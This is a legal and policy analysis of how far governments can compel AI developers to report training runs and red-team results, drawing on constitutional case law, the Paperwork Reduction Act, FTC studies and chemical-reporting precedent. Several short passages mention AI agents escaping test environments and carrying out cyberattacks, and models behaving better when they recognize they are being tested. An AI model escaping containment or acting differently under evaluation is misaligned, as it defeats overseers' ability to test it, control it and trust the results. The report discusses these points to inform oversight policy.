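A developer that faces a formal demand, such as a survey, subpoena or reporting rule, can argue in court that the demand violates the Constitution. It might object that the demand is an unreasonable search, forces self-incrimination, takes property without payment, or compels speech. Companies have lost most cases about searches and self-incrimination. The property objection depends largely on what officials do with a company's secrets after collecting them. The law on compelled speech is the least settled, especially when a company must state opinions as well as facts.

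These objections are separate from the dispute over whether AI falls within "national defense" under section 705, because the Constitution limits even demands that Congress has clearly authorized.

### Unreasonable searches

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a violation. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers tried to hold the Labor Department to a similar standard. The department's wage and hour administrator had subpoenaed their records to learn whether the federal wage law covered them and whether they were breaking it. The publishers refused to comply, saying that he was fishing for evidence without having charged them with anything and that a court should first decide whether the law applied to them.

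The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the administrator. Nobody had entered the publishers' premises or seized anything, so there had been no actual search. For an order to produce company records, the justices replaced probable cause with an easier standard. Congress must have authorized the investigation for a purpose within its power, and the documents must be relevant to the investigation. The order must also describe the documents adequately without asking for too many. Officials need no charge or complaint. The Court noted that judges had often approved "general or statistical investigations", which describes BIS's industry surveys well.

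The best-known version of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered 20 salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and they had reported on their compliance. More than four years later, the commission demanded new reports covering prices and terms of sale since January 1944, although it had no evidence of a violation. Morton Salt and International Salt doubted that the commission had the power to demand this information and declined to supply the details. The government sued for the reports and for penalties of $100 a day from each company.

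In United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), the Supreme Court ruled against companies that had challenged the Federal Trade Commission's demand for reports. Under the Court's test, the agency must have authority for its inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. Even "official curiosity" about whether a corporation was obeying the law could be reason enough to ask. The commission had never used its reporting power this way, but the Court held that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. The Bureau of Industry and Security could rely on that holding if a developer objected that the bureau had never before used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to ask for safety tests.

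A report on Larkfield's training run would pass this test easily. The dates, the number of chips and the total operations are definite facts relevant to a study of the country's AI capacity. A request for the results of all cyberattack tests since March would probably pass too, if the agency had authority to study threats to power grids. A standing duty to report is not a problem in itself either. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report cash transactions above $10,000.

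An open-ended question is more vulnerable to challenge. Suppose BIS had used the "other information" topic in its proposed rule to ask Larkfield for everything bearing on the safety of its model. That could mean only the red-team report, or every message an engineer ever sent about a bug. Larkfield could fairly argue that the demand was too indefinite and would cost too much to answer.

Simply refusing would be unwise, however. Morton Salt and International Salt had never asked the commission to narrow its order, so the Court would not consider whether the order was excessive. Larkfield would first have to ask BIS to limit the question, preferably with evidence of what a full answer would cost. BIS would probably agree to narrow it, which would remove most of the objection and leave the company with a clearer question and perhaps a few weeks' delay.

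The salt case is also relevant to model weights. One of the companies warned that if the commission won, it could make carmakers file automobiles with their reports. The Court called this example "extravagant" and said that the commission's power did not extend nearly that far. A developer could argue that handing over a model's weights is like filing the car. That argument would support Ball and Frazier's doubts about using the DPA to obtain a model.

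Officials who want to inspect a company's premises face a stricter rule. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an Idaho businessman refused to let a workplace safety inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for him. An inspector can get such a warrant without evidence of a specific violation, for example by showing that the agency chose the business under a neutral inspection plan. The Court has made exceptions for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as liquor and firearms. AI development has no such history, so BIS would probably need a warrant to check Larkfield's defenses in person if the company objected.

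### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to incriminate themselves, but companies have no such right. The U.S. Supreme Court traced this rule to *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Braswell had run his business through corporations and argued that producing their records would incriminate him personally, but he had to produce them. The lower courts had rejected his argument that a corporation could be so small that it was only its owner under another name.

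A developer cannot avoid the rule by choosing a different legal form. In a brief about grand jury subpoenas, the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) quoted a trial judge who applied the rule to "collective businesses such as LLCs" (limited liability companies). Larkfield would therefore have to hand over its training records and red-team logs even if they showed it had broken a state safety law.

The company's employees keep the privilege against self-incrimination for their own testimony. If the head of the red team feared prosecution, he could refuse to answer incriminating questions under oath. Officials might then have the logs of all ten attempts but no explanation from the person who understood them best, unless they granted him immunity.

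BIS's proposed rule also covered individuals who train models themselves. They have the privilege against self-incrimination, but the U.S. Supreme Court limited its use for business records in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). Wartime price rules required Shapiro, a fruit and produce wholesaler, to preserve the kinds of sales records he already kept. In September 1944, officials subpoenaed that month's invoices and ledgers. When his lawyer asked whether he would get immunity in return, the presiding official replied that he would get whatever immunity the law gave him.

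In Shapiro v. United States (1948), the government compelled Shapiro to produce his business records and then prosecuted him for tie-in sales, in which a buyer must take one product to get another. He said that officials had used the records to find evidence against him. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that he had no immunity because the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination does not protect records that a valid regulation requires a business to keep. The majority accepted that there must be limits to such requirements but did not define them. Justice Frankfurter objected that Congress could now turn private papers into public ones by ordering people to keep them.

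Twenty years later the U.S. Supreme Court set some limits in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Federal law required people who took bets to register and pay a tax, and tax offices gave prosecutors lists of those who had paid. Since nearly every state broadly banned gambling, registering amounted to a confession, and the Court held that Marchetti could invoke the privilege against self-incrimination. It limited *Shapiro* to records of a kind the business customarily keeps and that resemble public documents. The rules requiring those records must also be essentially regulatory, rather than aimed at people suspected of crimes.

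Training a model is legal, so an individual developer required to report the date and size of a training run would probably lose a claim of privilege. The developer would have a stronger claim against a new duty to describe their own failures in an incident report, if the same facts made up a crime. This protection would rarely matter, because almost everyone who can afford to train a frontier model does so through a company. Most developers would therefore still face the problem Hoefer raised, that candid incident reports can help prosecutors. Congress could address it by limiting how the government may use the reports.

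### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. Monsanto relied on this clause after Congress changed the pesticide law in 1978. The company had spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to register a pesticide before anyone could sell it. The new law let the EPA consider Monsanto's data when a competitor applied to register a product. It also let the agency release much of the data to the public.

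In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as such, and that owners lose that property once others can see or use the secret. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended mainly on whether the company had a reasonable expectation, backed by its investment, that the EPA would keep the data secret. The answer varied with the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data:

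| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could later use or release be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about the secrecy of safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | The EPA would not release trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without consent | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | Only limited protection, including ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients | No, if the EPA followed the statute |

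For data submitted before 1972, Monsanto pointed to the Trade Secrets Act, which punishes officials for unauthorized disclosures. The Supreme Court said that the act did not promise companies confidentiality, and that a firm in a heavily regulated industry should have known Congress might later favor disclosure. Justice O'Connor, dissenting on this point, was "frankly puzzled", because the government regulated pesticides at least as heavily after 1972 as before. The majority's better reason was that Congress explicitly promised confidentiality in 1972. From 1978, Monsanto knew that the promise no longer applied, and it chose to submit data anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products.

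Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using the data and could only sue for compensation afterward. That is a poor remedy for a developer, since a competitor that learned how Larkfield trained its model would still know after Larkfield was paid. Because the remedy is compensation, a takings objection will seldom prevent a federal agency from collecting a report.

If Congress promised to keep training reports secret and later had them published, Larkfield would have a good claim for compensation. Its claim would be weaker if the statute had provided for publication from the start. But for data submitted after 1978, the Court assumed that Monsanto had given up some secrecy in exchange for a registration. Larkfield needs no federal license to release a model, so a reporting law would give it nothing comparable in return.

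That difference helped the tobacco companies in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required them to report each brand's additives, in order of weight, to state health officials, who could publish the lists if they found that this could reduce health risks. The companies treated their recipes as trade secrets, and the additive lists they already gave the federal government did not reveal which brand contained what. The full First Circuit appeals court blocked the requirement as an unconstitutional taking. The judges in the majority did not agree on a single opinion, but the lead opinion rejected the state's argument that permission to keep selling cigarettes was adequate payment for the secrets.

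The Supreme Court later made a similar distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins that growers had to set aside for the government. The Court said that selling raisins was not a special government benefit, and it distinguished raisins from pesticides, whose dangers the government could require makers to disclose. A frontier model that can break into a power grid seems more like a pesticide, although the same model may be used mostly for harmless tasks, such as helping students with essays.

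The objection is stronger against publishing a training report than against publishing a test result. A trade secret must give its owner an advantage over competitors who do not know it. A detailed training recipe, including the mix of data, clearly does. The bare fact that Larkfield's model reached the grid controls in three of ten attempts would embarrass the company but would not help a competitor build a better model. The steps of the attack, or the design of an unusually good test, are more likely to qualify as trade secrets. Larkfield would have little basis for a claim over any of this information while the agency kept it secret.

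### Compelled speech

The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. If a law compels a particular message, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Most laws fail this test. Requirements for product labels and financial warnings survive largely because courts are more lenient when a law compels factual statements in commercial speech.

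The lenient test for compelled commercial disclosure comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for women harmed by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld this part of the discipline, holding that a state may require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it is selling, provided the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have since accepted other reasons for disclosure, such as public health.

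The Court showed the limits of the lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed clinics for pregnant women, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The lenient test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and concerned a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they had no license. Although this disclosure was factual, the Court found that the state had not justified the burden, which could include printing the notice in many languages.

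California required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state attorney general received and published the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on contested political subjects. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports did not offer anything for sale and so were not commercial speech. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the requirement.

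### The challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 is the first AI disclosure law to face a serious test under these cases. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must address twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), an illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings might learn where a dataset came from and when its data was collected, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

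Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general at the end of 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training data transparency law. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The suit made compelled speech and takings claims and also argued that the law was too vague. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law, replied that xAI was claiming secrecy for material it got from other people. That is a good political argument but a weaker legal one, because a company can own a secret compilation of public facts. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to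 comply.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI data disclosure law while the case continued. He said that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove a violation of its free-speech rights or any other constitutional defect, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision when it describes it as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

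xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom". California responded that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, also supported the state. It argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products, a position set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. The court heard the case on November 18 and, as Popular AI reported, had published no decision by November 28.

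The state has a reasonable chance of defeating the speech claim. A dataset's source and collection dates are facts about the company's own product, unlike the abortion notice in *NIFLA*, and disclosing them requires no opinion about hate speech. xAI's best reply is probably that a detailed summary helps competitors more than customers, so the lenient test should not save the law. The takings claim depends on how much detail the state demands, since a general enough summary would reveal no secret.

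### Whether confidentiality answers the objection

AB 2013 requires public statements, whereas BIS's proposed rule would have required reports to an agency. There is a good argument that the First Amendment objection is much weaker for confidential reports. A confidential report does not make Larkfield carry a message to its customers, and it leaves the company free to describe its model in public however it likes. Governments also routinely collect tax returns, safety records and production figures from businesses. If every question in such filings were compelled speech under strict scrutiny, much ordinary regulation would be at risk of being struck down.

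In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings and asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for an exemption, but refused to give the commission the information it needed to judge the request. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the manager's claim that requiring it to submit information confidentially to the commission was unconstitutional compelled speech. The court declined to decide whether publication would be unconstitutional, because the commission had not published anything.

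Developers can argue that the First Amendment protects a right not to speak, whoever the audience is. The Ninth Circuit largely accepted this argument in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required online businesses to assess in writing whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. Although the law kept the assessments confidential, the court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because businesses had to give opinions about potential harm and plan how to reduce it. The court distinguished this from a duty to report purely factual information.

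A promise of confidentiality cannot cure every First Amendment problem. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to tell the state attorney general who their major donors were, although the state was supposed to keep the names secret. But that case concerned donors' freedom to support causes privately, and an AI developer's test results involve no comparable freedom.

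For Larkfield, much would depend on how a question is worded. "How many of the ten attempts reached the grid controls?" has a factual answer, as does a question about the size of the training run. Answering "Does the model present an unacceptable risk to critical infrastructure?" requires judging how likely an attack is and how much danger society should tolerate. An engineer who reports three successes out of ten could reasonably disagree with her employer about whether the risk is acceptable.

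Even for opinions, the reply does not settle the question. The laws in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* both made companies judge other people's speech, while whether a model can help someone attack a grid is mainly a technical question. A court might therefore treat the answer more like an engineer's safety assessment of a bridge. If the court applied strict scrutiny, the government would have a compelling interest in preventing the attack, but Larkfield could argue that officials had the less intrusive alternative of testing the model and forming their own opinion. Government testers already do this under voluntary agreements.

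An agency could avoid much of the difficulty by asking for facts, along with any risk assessments the company has already written. A demand for an existing document does not make anyone form or express a new opinion, so it would ordinarily have to satisfy only the test from *Morton Salt*. But a company that expected such demands might stop writing candid assessments.

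## Procedural limits, and the lawsuits that delayed or stopped a collection

An agency with clear authority to question companies can still lose in court because it sent out its form too quickly. This happened to the Energy Information Administration (EIA) in 2024, when a judge blocked its emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners after four weeks. In the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) won its case against hundreds of large manufacturers, but the litigation took so long that the agency's survey had produced little by the end of the decade.

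### Approval before questions

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 covers most federal questionnaires, whether answering is compulsory or voluntary. It applies when an agency asks ten or more people or organizations identical questions, or imposes identical reporting or record-keeping duties on them. It covers questions about opinions as well as facts, "regardless of form or format", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information*. An email asking twelve AI developers to answer the same three questions voluntarily would therefore count.

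The agency first publishes its plans and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the form to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and the public gets another 30 days to comment. OMB has 60 days to decide. If it approves the form, it assigns a control number valid for up to three years.

These steps take at least four months if OMB uses all the time it is allowed. Suppose officials hear on July 15 that Larkfield's model has reached the controls of a simulated grid, and they publish a draft questionnaire for all developers the same day. The first comment period would end on September 13 and OMB's review on November 12. If Larkfield then had 30 days to answer, its response would be due on December 12, about three months after it released the model.

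Agencies have a strong reason to wait for approval, because nobody can penalize a company for ignoring a form that lacks a valid control number. Larkfield could ignore an unapproved form and raise the missing number as a complete defense whenever the government tried to penalize it. Courts have not let people use this defense to escape a duty that Congress itself imposed, such as filing a tax return, so a reporting duty written into a statute would be harder to ignore than one an agency created.

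OMB can also approve a family of similar forms in advance, which saves time on each one. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, has proposed writing that practice into law and replacing the two comment periods with a single 30-day period.

For emergencies, OMB can let an agency skip the usual waiting periods. The agency must need the information sooner, and it must show one of the following:

- waiting would probably cause public harm
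- something unexpected has happened
- waiting would probably disrupt the collection or make the agency miss a legal deadline

An emergency approval lasts no more than 180 days, so an agency cannot run a standing reporting duty on one for long.

### When the industry has fewer than ten members

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an agency might question all of them without reaching ten, although the counting rules make this harder. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an agency must count everyone it questions within 12 months, along with any independent organization to which a recipient is likely to pass the form. Separately incorporated subsidiaries count too. If five developers each had to forward the questions to a cloud subsidiary, the total would be ten.

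The regulations also treat any rule of general application as reaching ten or more persons, however few companies it affects. BIS therefore needed OMB's approval for its proposed quarterly reports, even though it thought there might be no respondents.

A single letter to six developers is a closer case. The regulations presume that an agency has reached ten respondents if it questions all or most of an industry. If the six are the whole industry, officials can try to rebut the presumption by showing that there are only six. If the industry also includes dozens of smaller developers, six may be too few to trigger the presumption. The agency has a reasonable argument in both cases, although Larkfield could still argue that subsidiaries that would have to help with the answers count toward the ten.

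Officials could instead ask each company different questions, since the act covers only identical ones. But they would then have trouble comparing the answers, and comparison is usually the purpose of questioning a whole industry.

### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

On January 24, 2024, EIA asked OMB for emergency approval of a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners, which run warehouses full of computers to earn bitcoin and similar currencies. OMB approved it two days later. According to Rowe (2024), the survey covered 82 companies. It asked where their facilities were and how much electricity they used.

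EIA argued that a sharp rise in bitcoin's price was encouraging more mining while cold weather strained the power grid. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the survey, said the aim was to prevent outages and price spikes during extreme weather the following winter. That was a sensible reason to collect the data, but it hardly justified skipping the comment periods, because EIA could have started the ordinary process in January and finished it well before the next winter.

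Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on February 22. The next day, when enforcement was due to begin, EIA promised not to penalize anyone before March 25, and to store any answers it received separately and not share them. Judge Alan Albright did not think this was enough, because the promise did not bind OMB or the rest of the Energy Department, and nobody could enforce it.

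The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) stopped the government from collecting the data for 14 days. The judge found that EIA's evidence of an emergency would probably "fall far short" of what the law required. EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. After looking at the form, the judge called EIA's estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". He treated the cost of answering as irreparable harm because the companies could not recover it if the survey later proved unlawful.

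The estimate mattered because it undercut the government's claim that answering would cost almost nothing. Opponents might have challenged BIS's low estimate for the AI reporting rule in a similar way.

The parties settled on March 1, on terms that the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) called "very favorable" to the plaintiffs. EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received and any that arrived later. It could propose the survey again, but only with a normal comment period. EIA told Fortune (2024) that it still hoped to work with the miners to give the public a clear picture of their energy use.

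The judge made only a preliminary finding, and he did not question EIA's power under the energy laws of the 1970s to make companies report. The agency would probably have got its data if it had spent four months on the ordinary process. Instead, the companies that answered promptly did work they could have avoided, without loss, by waiting. Other companies may therefore delay the next time they receive an emergency form.

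An agency investigating AI might have a better claim to an emergency than EIA did. If a model had just escaped a test environment and attacked another company, officials could plausibly say that something unexpected had happened and they needed to know whether other developers had seen the same behavior. Their claim would be weaker if they were worried about the steady growth of training runs, which everyone expects.

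### The Line of Business program

The conglomerates of the 1960s made it harder for the FTC to monitor competition, because a company that made both soup and machine tools could publish a single profit figure that didn't show which business was earning the money. The FTC wanted companies to divide their revenues, costs, profits and assets among about 260 manufacturing categories, so that it could look for industries with unusually high profits and decide where to investigate competition.

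The FTC first ordered 345 companies to report figures for 1973. Some sued in Delaware and New York before the agency could enforce the orders, and it eventually gave up on that round. In August 1975 it ordered about 450 of the country's largest manufacturers to report their figures for 1974. Of these, 180 asked the FTC to withdraw the orders. It refused and took the companies that still would not comply to federal court in Washington. A companion survey, which asked 1,100 companies about their shipments of each product, drew another 390 objections.

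The companies lost in *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the FTC could order companies to file reports without formal rulemaking because such an order is an investigative step, much like a subpoena. The court applied the lenient test from *Morton Salt* and found the questions relevant to the FTC's study of industry performance.

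The trial judge had invited the companies to submit five sworn estimates of the cost of answering each survey. Even the highest estimates were trivial compared with the companies' operating budgets. The appeals court said a company had to show that answering would threaten to disrupt its normal business. A developer spending billions of dollars on chips would find that nearly impossible to show for a questionnaire of ordinary length.

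The companies also feared that the FTC might publish figures from which a competitor could work out their profits. The court said this was no reason to withhold the reports, because the FTC had not decided to publish anything that would identify the companies. The companies could object if it later decided to do so.

By then almost three years had passed since the orders. In April 1979, GAO (1979) reported that the FTC had not yet published any Line of Business reports, mainly because of the litigation, and that about 40 percent of the companies had supplied no data. It concluded that the program had achieved none of its objectives. The FTC had spent about $1.2 million over five years and estimated that four annual reports could cost the companies more than $37 million.

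The FTC estimated that each report would cost a company $24,000 on average, while five companies in the litigation gave figures ranging from $150,000 to $3 million. The trial judge thought the companies' figures were inflated because they assumed better data than the FTC had asked for. The FTC's instructions let companies use estimates, which made the form cheaper to complete, but the estimates and the companies' different accounting methods gave critics reasons to doubt the results. GAO could not determine whether those doubts were justified because secrecy rules kept everyone outside the FTC from examining the data.

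The FTC eventually collected reports for 1974 through 1977, covering more than 4,000 lines of business. Earlier studies had found higher profits in industries dominated by a few companies, and many economists had suspected collusion. The new data suggested that any such link had more to do with the efficiency or dominance of individual large companies, although a former head of the FTC's economics bureau might have disputed that reading. Economists also used the data in a major study of whether mergers paid off. The research was valuable but came too late to have much influence on which cases the FTC chose, and in 1980 the U.S. Congress limited the data to statistical purposes.

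The FTC stopped collecting data in 1981, after a change of administration, and formally ended the program in 1984. James Miller, who became chairman in 1981, later said that influential opponents in Congress were a large part of the reason. Business groups had lobbied hard against the program, and the FTC was trying to avoid unnecessary fights with a hostile Congress. Many economists had also lost faith in accounting profits as a measure of competition. The lawsuits also contributed by taking up years in which the FTC might have produced results worth defending.

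A similar delay would do more damage to a survey of AI developers. Profit figures from 1974 were still useful to economists in 1985, but a report on Larkfield's model that arrived three years late would describe a product the company had probably replaced several times.

### The FTC's orders to AI companies

The FTC ran the Line of Business program under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which requires no emergency and has no expiry date. The section lets the agency order companies to file annual or special reports on their business, conduct and practices, or to answer specific questions about them in writing. The FTC can require answers under oath and ask a federal court to enforce the order.

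Section 6(b) is in some ways a better basis for questions about AI safety than section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The FTC would not have to connect Larkfield's tests to the national defense, and it could ask for a new report every year. But the FTC Act generally does not cover genuine nonprofits, and the Paperwork Reduction Act applies to identical orders sent to ten or more recipients. The FTC has kept its orders to AI companies below that number.

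In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the cloud companies' investments in the two AI developers. A staff report published almost a year later (FTC, 2025) described deals in which cloud companies gained rights to a share of a developer's revenue, some influence over its decisions and access to sensitive technical information. The developers committed to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for competitors to get chips and engineers. The orders produced a useful account of contracts that had been largely secret, but they were about competition and revealed little about what the models could do.

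In its next set of orders, in September 2025, the FTC asked seven companies about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies tested them for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. These questions came closer to requesting red-team results than the earlier orders had. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had pushed for the study after reports that employees might have warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users.

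In 2026 the FTC moved from studying AI companies to investigating them. On September 30 it confirmed that it had opened an investigation that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and others over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also extended to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

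In *Scoop*, an Axios article, Curi (2026) reported that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, on October 14. Her source said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked both companies for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarizes Curi's article, the FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later.

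These demands have practical advantages over section 6(b) orders. The Paperwork Reduction Act exempts them, so the FTC can send any number of them without OMB's approval. The FTC can also send them to nonprofits such as METR, and can use them to obtain existing documents and testimony as well as written answers.

Investigators use subpoenas to build legal cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Another developer could reasonably conclude that reporting an incident invites a subpoena, which would make the White House task force's November offer of lenient treatment harder to believe.

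## How completely and truthfully firms have answered

An agency that wins in court still depends on the company to supply the information. Officials can easily tell when a company has refused to answer, but they have much more trouble spotting omissions. Omissions were the main problem in the chemical industry, the closest precedent for reporting red-team results.

### Four tests of an answer

The quality of a company's compliance depends on whether it answered and whether its answer was complete, accurate and usable by the agency. A complete and accurate answer can still come too late for the agency to use.

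If BIS asked five developers how often their models reached the controls of a simulated power grid, and all five eventually replied, BIS could report a response rate of 100 percent.

| Developer | What it sends | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Three successes in ten attempts, with logs and a description of the method | None |
| Developer A | No successes by its own staff, leaving out a contractor's tests, which succeeded twice | Completeness |
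| Developer B | One success in ten attempts, although its logs show four | Accuracy |
| Developer C | No successes, without saying how long the model had or whether its safeguards were on | Usability |
| Developer D | A full and accurate account, two months after releasing the model | Usability |

Only one of the answers BIS received is reliable, and BIS cannot tell which one from the response rate. Officials would have to know about the contractor to detect the problem with Developer A's answer. The chipmakers that withheld customers' names in 2021 left an obvious gap, but a developer can omit a test without revealing that it took place. Officials would need the logs to detect the problem with Developer B's answer. Developer C's failure is partly BIS's fault, because BIS did not ask about the method.

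An honest company can also give inaccurate answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its developer could truthfully report a good result and still mislead the government, and penalties for lying would not prevent that.

### Overdue studies from the chemical industry

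Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately, without being asked, if it obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. Private citizens can also sue to enforce some of the act's requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, whereas section 705 leaves enforcement to the government.

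By 1991 the duty had been in force for 14 years, and the EPA wanted any studies that companies should already have sent. Companies told the agency that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. A company that found an overdue study would have to report it and so admit a violation. Fines could reach $25,000 a day, so a study filed a year late could in theory cost about $9.1 million. EPA (1991) insisted that its interpretation of the duty had not changed, but offered a one-time amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program, to companies that searched their files and reported what they found.

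Companies that joined agreed to pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects on people and $6,000 for any other overdue study, up to $1 million per company. At $6,000 each, a company would reach the limit with its 167th study and pay nothing for further ones. In a later notice, EPA (1991) urged companies to send studies as they found them and warned that it would look unfavorably on requests for more time from any company that had sent nothing by November 29, 1991.

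More than 100 companies took part and handed over roughly 10,000 studies and reports. This is strong evidence that earlier reporting had been badly incomplete, but not every submission was necessarily a violation. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "substantial risk", and a company that had reached the payment limit could submit doubtful studies at no extra charge to protect itself from later penalties. Even if half the studies were doubtful, thousands would remain that the EPA should have seen years earlier.

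Some information also remained undisclosed despite the amnesty. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical the company used to make some Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* reports that the complaint focused on what DuPont knew as early as 1981 about contamination at the plant, and on undisclosed studies of possible birth defects. The EPA alleged that the withheld information included a 1981 blood test suggesting that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The agency learned of much of this from a local residents' lawyer, who had obtained company documents through a lawsuit.

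DuPont settled in December 2005, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) announced that it was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. The settlement covered eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e), involving information that DuPont had obtained between 1981 and 2004. The EPA's complaints had originally alleged four violations. The agency added the other four counts after obtaining more information during the case, which suggests that its investigators had at first seen only part of what was missing.

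DuPont said the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability", according to ENR, a construction industry magazine. CBS News' *DuPont Stuck With Big Teflon Fine* reported that DuPont's general counsel, Stacey Mobley, said the company could have litigated for several years but wanted to move on. That was a reasonable business decision. The penalty equaled a little over three hours of the company's sales, which were about $27 billion that year.

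The EPA attributes its later orders to protect drinking water around the plant partly to information gathered through the settlement. Neighbors might have had that protection earlier if DuPont had reported what it knew in the 1980s.

Chemicals differ from AI models in ways that affect each of the tests. A chemical's toxicity does not change, so a study from 1981 was still useful in 2005, while a red-team result might be out of date within a year. Toxicology studies are separate documents that the EPA could count and price. Larkfield's ten attacks on the grid might count as one study or ten, and an important finding might appear only in a message between two engineers. A law requiring AI developers to report "substantial risks" would therefore leave even more room for argument about what they had to send.

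On the other hand, outsiders can check some AI results much faster. Repeating a long animal study can take years, while government testers with access to Larkfield's model could repeat its grid attack within days. Their success rate might differ from Larkfield's without anyone having lied, because results depend on the tools and time a model gets. But if Larkfield had reported no successes and the testers succeeded eight times in ten, Larkfield would need to explain the difference.

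### What a company gains by leaving something out

Suppose Larkfield has annual revenue of $20 billion, which is modest for a frontier developer in late 2026. It would take in $10,000, the maximum fine in section 705, about every 16 seconds. The fine deters even less when the company thinks it will probably never have to pay.

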